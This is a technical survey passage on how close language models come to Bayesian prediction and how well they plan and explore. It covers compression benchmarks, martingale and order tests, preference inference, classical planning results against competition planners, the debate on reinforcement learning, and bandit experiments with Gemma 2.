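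Zhang and colleagues also analyze a simplified bandit problem in which every inferior option comes in m equivalent versions. They prove that a search that counts these versions separately eventually has m times the regret of one that shares the counts. With ten wordings of each bad idea, the first search would waste about ten times as much effort. The proof assumes that the search that shares counts already knows which options are equivalent, whereas the practical method has to estimate this.

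In experiments, the new counts improved average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Using them only when answering added 3.8 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.7 points for a 4-billion-parameter model. Using them in training as well raised the gains over standard tree search to 5.0 and 4.4 points. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the gains may not carry over to the largest models.

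Search over real tool use is also limited, unlike search in board games, because some actions can't be undone. A program can take back an imagined chess move, and a language model can look up a fact on one branch and then return to try another. But the model can't take back an email it sends during its search, so it has to predict the consequences of such an action before taking it.

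## How close language models come to Bayesian prediction

A low average loss on text doesn't show that a language model's probabilities are close to the Bayesian ideal in the situations where an agent has to act. This matters for planning because an agent that must predict the effects of an email before sending it can choose only as well as it predicts. Discussions of language models' planning often take good prediction for granted, since developers train the models mainly on prediction.

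### How a model learns from its prompt

A language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, even though its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. It has the same explanation as the Bayesian updating of networks trained on many different coins. A document's language, its author's habits and the rule behind a list all affect how the text continues, so a model must infer them from the preceding text to achieve low loss.

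In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, explain that the proposal treats training text as a mixture of hidden Markov models, which generate text by moving between states that the reader can't see. If z stands for the hidden "concept" behind a document, *Everything Is Prediction* gives the ideal next prediction as

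$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\int p(x_{t+1}\mid z)\,p(z\mid x_{1:t})\,dz$$

Suppose a prompt contains the line "2 → 4", and the training text had equal numbers of lists that double a number, lists that square it and lists that add 2. All three rules fit, so the mixture gives 6, 9 and 5 each a probability of one third as the partner of 3. If the next line is "3 → 6", only doubling still fits, so its probability rises to 1 and the mixture predicts 10 as the partner of 5, without any change to the network's weights.

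Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for internet text, so researchers either measure how well models compress data or test the models on artificial tasks where the ideal predictions are known.

### Better prediction is shorter code

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) uses arithmetic coding to turn language models into compressors. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the actual symbol's part, divides that among the possible second symbols, and so on. In the paper's example, the model gives A a probability of 0.45 and then gives I a probability of 0.6, so the text "AI" gets an interval 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 wide.

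The compressed file is a binary number that identifies the final interval, and anyone with the same model can reverse the steps to decode it. Halving the interval adds about one binary digit to the number. The interval's width is the product of the predicted probabilities, so the file's length is almost exactly the model's total log loss in bits. If one of two symbols appears three-quarters of the time and the model always gives it a probability of one half, the file uses 1 bit per symbol when an average of 0.81 would be enough. The extra 0.19 bits are the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's.

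Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. Each program handled 2,048 bytes at a time, and the table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gzip | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 48.1 |
| PNG (made for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 80.6 |
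| FLAC (made for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 88.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

These figures come from the 2026 review by Genewein and colleagues. The abstract of the 2023 paper gives Chinchilla slightly better results, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. By either set of figures, a model trained mostly on text compressed images and sound better than programs designed for them, so it must have learned to find fairly general patterns. The small transformer did not learn to do this, and the images it encoded came out twice their original size.

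The last column includes the model's size because the recipient needs the model to decompress the file. Without this rule, a program that contained all of Wikipedia could compress Wikipedia to almost nothing. Solomonoff induction similarly gives less prior weight to longer programs. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. LZMA2, a general-purpose compressor, reduces the same text to 23.0% when it can process the whole file at once. Chinchilla would need about 950 gigabytes of similar text before its better predictions made up for its size.

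One objection is that the weights aren't an independent assumption, since they were learned from data. Alternatively, the sender and the recipient can each train the same network from scratch as the data arrive, so that only the short training program is counted instead of the weights. Delétang and colleagues note that this method favours large networks but takes too much computation for models like theirs.

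### Compressing text that didn't exist during training

A model can also compress text well because it has memorised it. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) reduces this risk by using newly published text. It tested 80 models on 7,000 samples from July 2026. The best model in the main comparison, Google's Gemma-4-31B, compressed the text to 6.00% of its original size on average, or about half a bit per byte, not counting the size of the model itself. It compressed English fiction to 9.17% and C++ code to 3.16%.

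Larger models predict better, but each increase in size helps less. In the Qwen3.5 family, the average falls from 8.62% with 0.8 billion parameters to 6.98% with 4 billion and 6.59% with 9 billion. *Information Capacity* (2025) proposes another way to account for size, by comparing how well a model compresses text with how much computation it uses.

Tan and colleagues also measured how prediction changes through a scientific paper. For Qwen3-8B, the compressed size fell by 1.7 percentage points between the second kilobyte and kilobytes 16 to 32. Some of this drop may be because later parts of papers are easier to predict. But RWKV7, a recurrent model of similar size, compressed the same text slightly better than Qwen at the start and 0.37 points worse at the end, so the models differ in how much earlier text improves their predictions.

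Compression can rank predictors, but it can't show how close any of them is to the ideal, because nobody knows how far the text can be compressed. If Gemma compresses a text to 0.48 bits per byte, a perfect predictor might reach 0.45 or 0.2.

### A test every Bayesian predictor must pass

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found a way to test models without knowing their priors. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor's estimate can't change on average because of data it has only imagined. On the two-armed machine, the probability that arm B pays after one success is 2/3. If the player imagines another pull, it imagines a success with probability 2/3, which raises the estimate to 3/4, and a failure with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. The average is

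$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac23$$

Mathematicians call this the martingale property. If a model's estimate rose to 0.9 after the imagined success, its average estimate would be 0.77, so the estimate would have risen without any evidence. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a company has a language model generate the missing results, and the model's predictions drift while generating them, the company's decision will depend partly on invented evidence.

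Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models the results of 50 coin flips and had them continue the sequence. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, though GPT-4 often didn't. Over 100 flips, more models drifted out of that range. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a simple medical task written in words. The researchers suggest that training to follow instructions may explain why the newer GPT models did worse than GPT-3 on coin flips.

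Small errors can accumulate over long sequences. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 22% chance of making at least one within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short sequences, and the failures on the bell curve and the medical task occurred in sequences of 50 steps or fewer.

Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of training, so the failures measure how far real models are from that optimum. This is a fair defence of the theory, but nobody can work out from the theory alone how Bayesian a particular model is.

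### Bayesian on average over orderings

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail such tests and ask how much the failures add to the log loss. They concentrate on order. Reordering a list of coin flips shouldn't change the prediction, but it often changes a transformer's. Let b be the Bayesian prediction, q<sub>g</sub> the model's prediction when the data come in order g, and q̄ the average of the model's predictions over all orders. Then

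$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,q_g)\big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0$$

where J is the extra loss from seeing the data in only one order. Suppose the correct probability is 0.7, and the model gives 0.6 when the data come in one order and 0.8 when they come in the other. Its average is exactly right, but it still loses about 0.036 bits per prediction.

After 256 coin flips, the prediction of the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a 2024 model, diverged from the Bayesian prediction by 0.011 bits. Near even odds, that is an error of about six percentage points. Averaging the model's predictions over different orders of the flips reduced the divergence to about 0.001 bits, or two points. The small networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained on coin flips were off by about one point without averaging.

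A model could also do well on 256 flips just by counting, because by then the observed frequency is almost the same as the Bayesian answer, so short sequences are more informative. After four flips, the averaged predictions were much closer to the Bayesian answer than to the observed frequency, which gives no probability to a result that hasn't happened yet. They were about equally close to the rule that adds one to each count, but that rule is itself Bayesian, with a uniform prior. On a harder task, predicting a number from two others, the 7-billion-parameter model was still 0.318 bits from the ideal after 100 examples.

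Chlon and colleagues traced the order effect to the way transformers encode position. Small transformers they trained without position information gave the same prediction for every order. In practice the effect can be small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, averaging over 16 orders of the examples raised accuracy only from 69.9% to 70.1%.

An agent sees events in only one order, so accurate predictions on average over orders do little to help it. In the example above, if another arm paid 0.65, an agent that saw the data in the first order would choose that arm, although its predictions were correct on average.

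### Learning what a user wants

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests a less direct kind of inference than predicting coin flips, which takes little more than counting. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user preferred. The user has fixed, hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. There are only 624 possible sets of preferences, so a program can calculate the exact Bayesian answer.

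| Recommender | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on users' true choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian program's answers | 57% | 76% |

The smaller untrained models learned almost nothing from the user's choices and did little better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. Asking them to reason step by step or giving them 30 rounds didn't meaningfully improve their results. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* attributes such failures to simple heuristics, like assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. With real people, whose preferences are easier to guess, the untrained models did well from the start because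 they had a reasonable prior, but they hardly updated it and didn't improve over the rounds.

The last two rows show the fix, which Qiu and colleagues call Bayesian teaching. The Bayesian program often recommends the wrong flight in early rounds, yet the model learned more from its answers than from the correct ones. This is probably because the correct answers depend on user preferences the model can't know yet, which makes them look partly random, while the Bayesian program's answers depend only on what the model has also seen. On the two-armed machine, learning from an expert who knows which arm is better has the same weakness, because the expert's choices depend on information the learner doesn't have.

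Training Gemma only on flights also raised its accuracy on other tasks, from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on a shopping task with real products. The original model must therefore have had most of what it needed to update its beliefs, but its usual training hadn't led it to do so.

### Is deep learning a cheap form of Solomonoff induction?

Artificial tasks can't settle whether ordinary training pushes networks towards the universal ideal. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry debate a theoretical reason to think it does.

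Lucius observes that simple programs have more copies. Among all 20-bit strings, 2<sup>10</sup> begin with a given 10-bit program and only 2<sup>5</sup> begin with a given 15-bit one. If the computer ignores the remaining bits, a random string is 32 times as likely to run the shorter program, which is the same preference that Solomonoff's prior gives it. A network's weights may work in a similar way. A simple function leaves many weights free to take almost any value, so it fills far more of the space of possible weights than a complicated one. Fitting a large network to data would then favour simple explanations without anyone programming in that preference.

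Dmitry objects that gradient descent doesn't sample from this space. It moves in small steps, so it can find a solution only if a series of small improvements leads there. His example is parity, where the output depends on whether an odd number of inputs in a hidden subset are 1. With 50 inputs, each 0 or 1, the rule takes little more than 50 bits to describe, and linear algebra can usually identify the subset from slightly more than 50 random examples. But a guess that is wrong about a single input predicts the output correctly only half the time, no better than any other wrong guess. The gradient therefore carries almost no information about the hidden subset. Kaarel adds that people invent mathematical concepts by thinking about which concepts they need, and doubts that gradient descent could find most of them directly.

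Lucius agrees that what training can find matters a great deal, and calls the original argument a simplified story. In reply to Kaarel, Lucius argues that a system that learns in small steps can acquire rules for what to think about next, and that these rules can lead it to ideas small steps alone would miss. Dmitry accepts that a network with a grasp of language and logic could solve parity by a longer route.

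The objection defeats the strong version of the claim, because a Solomonoff predictor would learn parity easily. It is still plausible that training tends to find simple functions among those it can reach, and this would help explain why a text model can compress images. Even Genewein and colleagues, who favour the comparison with Solomonoff induction, write that the approximation gap is "still large today".

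### When a poor choice begins with a poor prediction

An experimenter can reasonably assume that a model's predictions are nearly ideal when it has seen a long run of simple, familiar data. When the model has few examples, has to infer hidden preferences, or has to imagine events far into the future, the experimenter has to check its beliefs before attributing a failure to poor planning.

Prediction errors can make a perfect planner look like a bad one. In the two-pull game, an agent that barely updates its estimate of B acts like a greedy one. If the estimate rises too far after an imagined success, to 0.8 rather than 2/3, expectimax tries B whenever A's reward is below 0.60. The correct threshold is about 0.56, so the agent would seem to explore too much.

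In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) separated errors in a model's beliefs from errors in using them. They used the flight task, which requires no look-ahead. They decoded each model's beliefs about the user from its activations and gave them to a program that makes the best choice for those beliefs. Gemma trained on Bayesian answers matched the ideal recommendation 84% of the time by itself and 86% with the program. Most of its remaining errors therefore seem to come from its beliefs, although the decoding may have missed some of the relevant information in the activations. For Gemma trained on true choices, the program raised agreement from 69% to 78%, so some of that model's errors also came from failing to make the best choice for its beliefs.

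In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tested people and newer models such as GPT-5 on a game with four buttons. One button lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. An optimal player is right in 67.8% of games, while people and the best models are right in about 61%.

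For each game, Guiomar and colleagues calculated the best conclusion the player could have drawn from the evidence they had collected. This let them measure separately how much the player lost by drawing the wrong conclusion and by pressing uninformative buttons. Longer written reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but reduced the loss from uninformative presses by only 3.0. With longer reasoning, several models drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press.

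## Language models on planning problems with known rules

Planning can be tested most cleanly when the planner has nothing to learn, because a poor choice can otherwise come from a poor prediction. In classical planning, the problem states every rule, the whole situation is visible, and each action has one certain result. As in Sokoban, expectimax then reduces to searching for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and no action has any value of information.

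### Any plan or the shortest plan

In Blocksworld, the best-known test problem, blocks stand in towers on a table and a robot hand moves them one at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, unstack a block from another, or stack it on another. Suppose A is on B, C stands next to them, and the goal is to have A on C. The hand could unstack A, put it on the table, pick it up again and stack it on C, which takes four actions, or it could unstack A and stack it directly on C, which takes two. Satisficing planning allows any plan that reaches the goal, including both of these, while optimal planning allows only a plan with the fewest actions, which here is the two-action plan.

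A valid plan in Blocksworld is easy to find by putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. This takes at most four actions per block and no look-ahead. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The number of possible arrangements also grows quickly, from 501 with five blocks to about 59 million with ten. Planning with known rules and a visible state takes polynomial time in the number of states, but a page of text can describe a problem with more states than any computer could list.

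### The early verdict

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues built *PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests of whether language models can plan. They found GPT-4 and an earlier GPT-3 model "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change". Their companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), used Blocksworld tasks with at most five blocks, most of which had a shortest plan of eight actions or fewer. GPT-3 and BLOOM, an open model, did poorly both at finding any plan and at finding the shortest one. In a preliminary test, people found a plan 78% of the time.

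The group also used Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but replaces the names of actions and relations with unrelated words. The change makes no difference to a program that follows the rules, but language models did far worse with the new names. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 family, an early series of reasoning models. Given one worked example, an o1 model solved about 41% of 600 Mystery tasks. It solved 37% on a version with random strings for names and no example. Fast Downward, a classical planning program, solved all of them in about a quarter of a second each, while the o1 model took between one and two minutes.

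### Frontier models against competition winners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) reached a different conclusion on much harder tasks. They have since extended the paper to models from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The classical planners were LAMA, an older standard, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core.

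| Planner or model | Tasks solved | Solved with all names scrambled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead varies by domain. The table below compares it with Scorpion Maidu and shows whether the model's written reasoning identified each domain after the scrambling.

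| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled | Recognised? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |
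| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |

The models do best where the same few actions repeat, as in Childsnack and Spanner. In the other six domains together, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 156 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 181. Gemini was clearly behind in Sokoban, where a planner has to consider the consequences of a move before making it.

After the names were scrambled, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer tasks both in the four domains it recognised (97, down from 104) and in the four it did not (134, down from 141). The loss was therefore no smaller in the domains it recognised, where it could have recalled a known method. However, Google's public interface shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the model might have recognised a domain without this appearing in the summary. Scrambling also made the model write much more, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens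 (a token is a word or part of a word).

### Long plans that need no search

In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal. Corrêa and colleagues note that it did this even when it could have kept part of a tower. This heuristic works without looking ahead, but it handles any goal arrangement immediately, as a planner would. A valid 1,000-step plan in this domain is therefore good evidence that a model can track a changing situation, but weak evidence that it searches.

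In Miconic, a lift can always serve its passengers one at a time, with at most four actions each: move, let the passenger board, move again, and let the passenger leave. A valid plan is therefore always easy to find, but the largest tasks have 470 passengers, so this method can take up to 1,880 actions. Gemini's nine failures in Miconic are more likely to be mistakes in a long sequence of actions than failures to find a plan. GPT-5 produced a correct Miconic plan of 1,729 steps.

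*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) also notes that long plans may repeat one simple pattern, while short Blocksworld plans can involve goals that interfere with each other. Its test set includes tasks with no solution, such as a delivery problem in which the destination city's only truck is missing. A model that applied a recipe without checking would produce a plan for these tasks too.

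Language models also use far more computation than the classical planners, which typically solve a task within seconds using 8 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory.

Results for other recent models vary with the tasks and the grading. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld tasks and all 48 tasks in Grippers, where robots carry balls between rooms. Fast Downward solved 27% and 15% of them within five minutes, but the researchers had chosen the tasks to be hard for classical planners. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on PlanBench in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller, faster model than Gemini 3 Pro, solved 97–99% of the tasks in four domains, including Mystery Blocksworld.

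In the same study, GPT-5.4 solved 7–49% of the tasks on its own, depending on the domain, but 90–100% when it wrote a formal description of the problem for a classical planner to solve. The low figures probably don't reflect what GPT-5.4 can do, because the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on its own on the same tests. The settings may have limited how much GPT-5.4 reasoned. Another language model also graded the answers by comparing each one with a reference plan, which is less reliable than using a plan checker.

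### When only the shortest plan counts

Corrêa and colleagues tested only satisficing planning, and they say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, measured how close Gemini 3 Pro comes to the shortest plan in Blocksworld. They built tasks for which a formula gives the minimum length:

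$$C_{\text{opt}}=\sum_{b}2\,d(b)+2\,(n-1)$$

Here n is the number of blocks in the goal tower and d(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b at the start. In one task, the goal is to put one block onto another, where the first starts with seven blocks on top of it and the second with three. Moving these ten blocks out of the way takes 20 actions and the final move takes 2, for a total of 22.

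Gemini produced the shortest possible plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks. The planner LAMA failed or gave longer plans on tasks with more than about 25, and a classical planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the tasks within its 60-second limit. But in these tasks no two goal blocks start in the same tower, so clearing each goal block in turn gives the shortest plan. A short program could do this without any search, while the general-purpose planners had to search for a plan.

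When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, the recipe was no longer optimal. Gemini still found a valid plan for about 58% of tasks, but it found a shortest plan for only 10%, down from 21%. Its valid plans were now typically 25–35% too long. Even on the easier tasks, nearly two-thirds of the valid plans weren't the shortest, which is more than the paper's description of "near-perfect precision" suggests.

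Gemini's written reasoning averaged about 47 tokens per step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was. Searching through alternatives usually takes more work per step as problems grow, so the constant rate suggests that the model was following a procedure it already knew. Bohnet and colleagues also read the rate as evidence of step-by-step simulation. The model also solved many of the same tasks in unfamiliar wording that described links in an abstract graph instead of blocks.

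The best recent results in optimal planning come from combining a language model with search. *LeanPlan* (2026), which shares three of its four authors with the frontier comparison, uses GPT-5.6 Sol to write a program for each domain that estimates how many actions remain before the goal. A classical search called A* then repeatedly extends the state with the lowest total of actions taken and estimated actions remaining. If the estimate is never too high, A* is certain to return a shortest plan.

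For the lift domain, the model's estimate counts two actions for each waiting passenger, one for each passenger aboard, and one for each floor the lift must still travel to. With two people waiting, one aboard and five floors to visit, at least 4 + 1 + 5 = 10 actions remain. The model also wrote a proof that each estimate is never too high, and the proof checker Lean verified it. A search algorithm then used the estimates to find plans, and solved 281 of 900 competition tasks optimally, compared with 221 for Scorpion, the leading optimal planner. On 270 tasks from domains that weren't public before the experiments, it solved 67, compared with Scorpion's 51.

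### Judging a step and judging what is reachable

A plan can fail because one of its steps breaks a rule or because it leads to a dead end. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether avoiding these failures takes one ability or two. They gave eleven open models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about planning problems. Some questions were about single steps, such as which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others were about the whole space of possibilities, such as which facts could ever become true or which must become true in every successful plan.

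Their statistical method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, then finds the values that best explain who answered what correctly. With two abilities that can't replace each other, the probability of a correct answer is

$$p=\sigma(\theta_1-b_1)\;\sigma(\theta_2-b_2)$$

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If a question gives a model factors of 0.95 and 0.10, its chance of success is about 0.10, and no improvement in the stronger ability can raise it above 0.10.

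This version fitted the answers better than a single ability did, but it only raised the accuracy of predictions about unseen answers from 84.7% to 86.1%. Letting strength in one ability compensate for weakness in the other gave no improvement over a single ability. In the Qwen3.5 models, size affected the judgement of local steps about 60 times as much as it affected the judgement of reachability. Written reasoning improved the judgement of local steps and slightly worsened the judgement of reachability.

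Huang and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct list of the reachable facts. Its accuracy on one group of reachability questions rose from 57% to 70%. When it had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy was 35%, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly. They conclude that the model can read such a list but can't produce one. That conclusion rests mainly on that one group of questions. The list didn't help on questions about facts that every plan must achieve, and accuracy on questions about which actions could ever become possible rose only from 7% to 10%.

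These results don't necessarily conflict with Gemini's performance against the classical planners. The study excluded the largest commercial models, which may have the ability that the tested models lacked. A model can also find one valid plan without knowing what else is reachable. Moving every block to the table, for example, doesn't require that knowledge. Sokoban does, because a player needs to know which positions are dead ends, and Gemini was behind on that game. A direct comparison would require testing the frontier models on the reachability questions.

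### What reinforcement learning added

GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the 360 planning tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning problems probably explains the difference. Reinforcement learning was central to that kind of training, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. Proofs that small transformers can learn search from reward show only that the explanation is possible.

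Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this training makes models more reliable without giving them new abilities. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems, using a measure called pass@k. A model passes a problem at k if at least one of k attempts is correct. With a success probability of p per attempt, this happens with probability

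$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that is right 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Training could raise its success rate on that problem to 90% and hardly change pass@256. The results for Qwen2.5-7B on a set of competition mathematics problems fit this picture:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
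| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues found that a model could solve new problems after it was trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. They suggest reinforcement learning may also make this possible if it includes better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment.

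One reply is that a weak model given many attempts can guess the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. On that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its original version at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But guessing can't explain all of the earlier result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Their programming tests are also almost impossible to pass by luck.

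A drop in the total number of solvable problems can also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable during training, but more stopped being solvable. The losses fit an earlier proof by Wang and colleagues that policy gradient steadily reduces the variety of a network's answers. Wang and colleagues also prove that Q-learning, which learns a value for each possible next step, can reach full training accuracy and keep that variety.

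*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of a new ability. The task is to write programs that sort robots by the coloured patterns they carry, in a programming language the researchers invented. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the problems in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reward training also failed, because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, until the model occasionally solved a whole problem, and switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole family of problems.

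Whether reinforcement learning helps can depend on a model's earlier training. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five algebra problems, where each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning helped only if the model had already seen examples of two-problem chains; being able to solve the separate problems was not enough.

Studies of network internals also reach different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in reinforcement learning and active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the final choice of output but not how the model represents arithmetic errors. Both findings can be true, since a model could gain a few new features and keep its old representation of errors.

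*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. They find that training on a mixture of problems mostly improves performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems does more to extend what a model can solve, but if it goes on for long, the model forgets how to solve easy ones. In a subject the model already knows well, the forgetting can outweigh the gains, so the model can solve fewer problems overall. In an unfamiliar subject it has little to forget, so the gains are visible.

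For long plans, the difference between reliability and ability matters less than the dispute suggests. Suppose a plan needs 100 correct steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time. It completes the plan about once in 38,000 attempts, so 1,024 attempts would probably all fail and the task would appear unsolvable. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 99.9%, the model completes the plan about 90% of the time. For practical purposes, it has gained the ability to complete the plan, even though it could already perform every step.

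## Language models choosing under uncertainty

Bandit games require a model to learn by acting, unlike planning problems with known rules. They are also the most direct test of whether a model that predicts well makes good choices, because an experimenter can check the model's written reasoning and its choice separately.

### What Gemma 2 worked out and what it did

Schmied and colleagues tested Gemma 2, a family of open Google models from 2024, in versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each prompt describes a room with coloured buttons and lists the earlier presses and their rewards. The model writes some brief reasoning and then picks a button, repeating this for 50 presses.

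The simplest measure is action coverage, the fraction of arms the model has tried at least once. With 10 arms, the smallest model tried 40% of them and the two larger ones tried 65%, and coverage barely rose after the first ten presses. Without written reasoning, every model tried about 25%. With 20 arms, even the largest models tried only 45%.

The smallest model also had a cruder fault, which Schmied and colleagues call frequency bias. They gave it invented histories that repeated one button up to 100 times. After many repetitions, it chose that button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did this only 14% of the time, but it was still greedy.

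To measure the knowing–doing gap, the researchers told the 27-billion-parameter model to use UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard bandit algorithm. UCB scores each arm as

$$Q(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(a)}}$$

where Q(a) is the arm's average reward so far, N(a) is the number of times the player has tried it, t is the number of pulls so far and C is a constant. Untried arms come first. The model's reasoning put the right arm on top in 87% of decisions. The paper's introduction reports that the model nevertheless acted greedily in 64% of those cases, while its detailed results give 58% greedy actions and 21% optimal ones. By the detailed figures, the greedy action was nearly three times as common as the one the model had just worked out to be best.

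Here, the "greedy" arm is the highest-scoring one among those the model has already tried, while the "optimal" arm is the highest-scoring of all. The two differ only when the top-scoring arm is untried, so the test captures cases where the model calculates that it should try a new arm and then chooses a familiar one. When Schmied and colleagues had every arm tried once at the start, the largest model nearly matched UCB, which shows that it could use information well once it had it.

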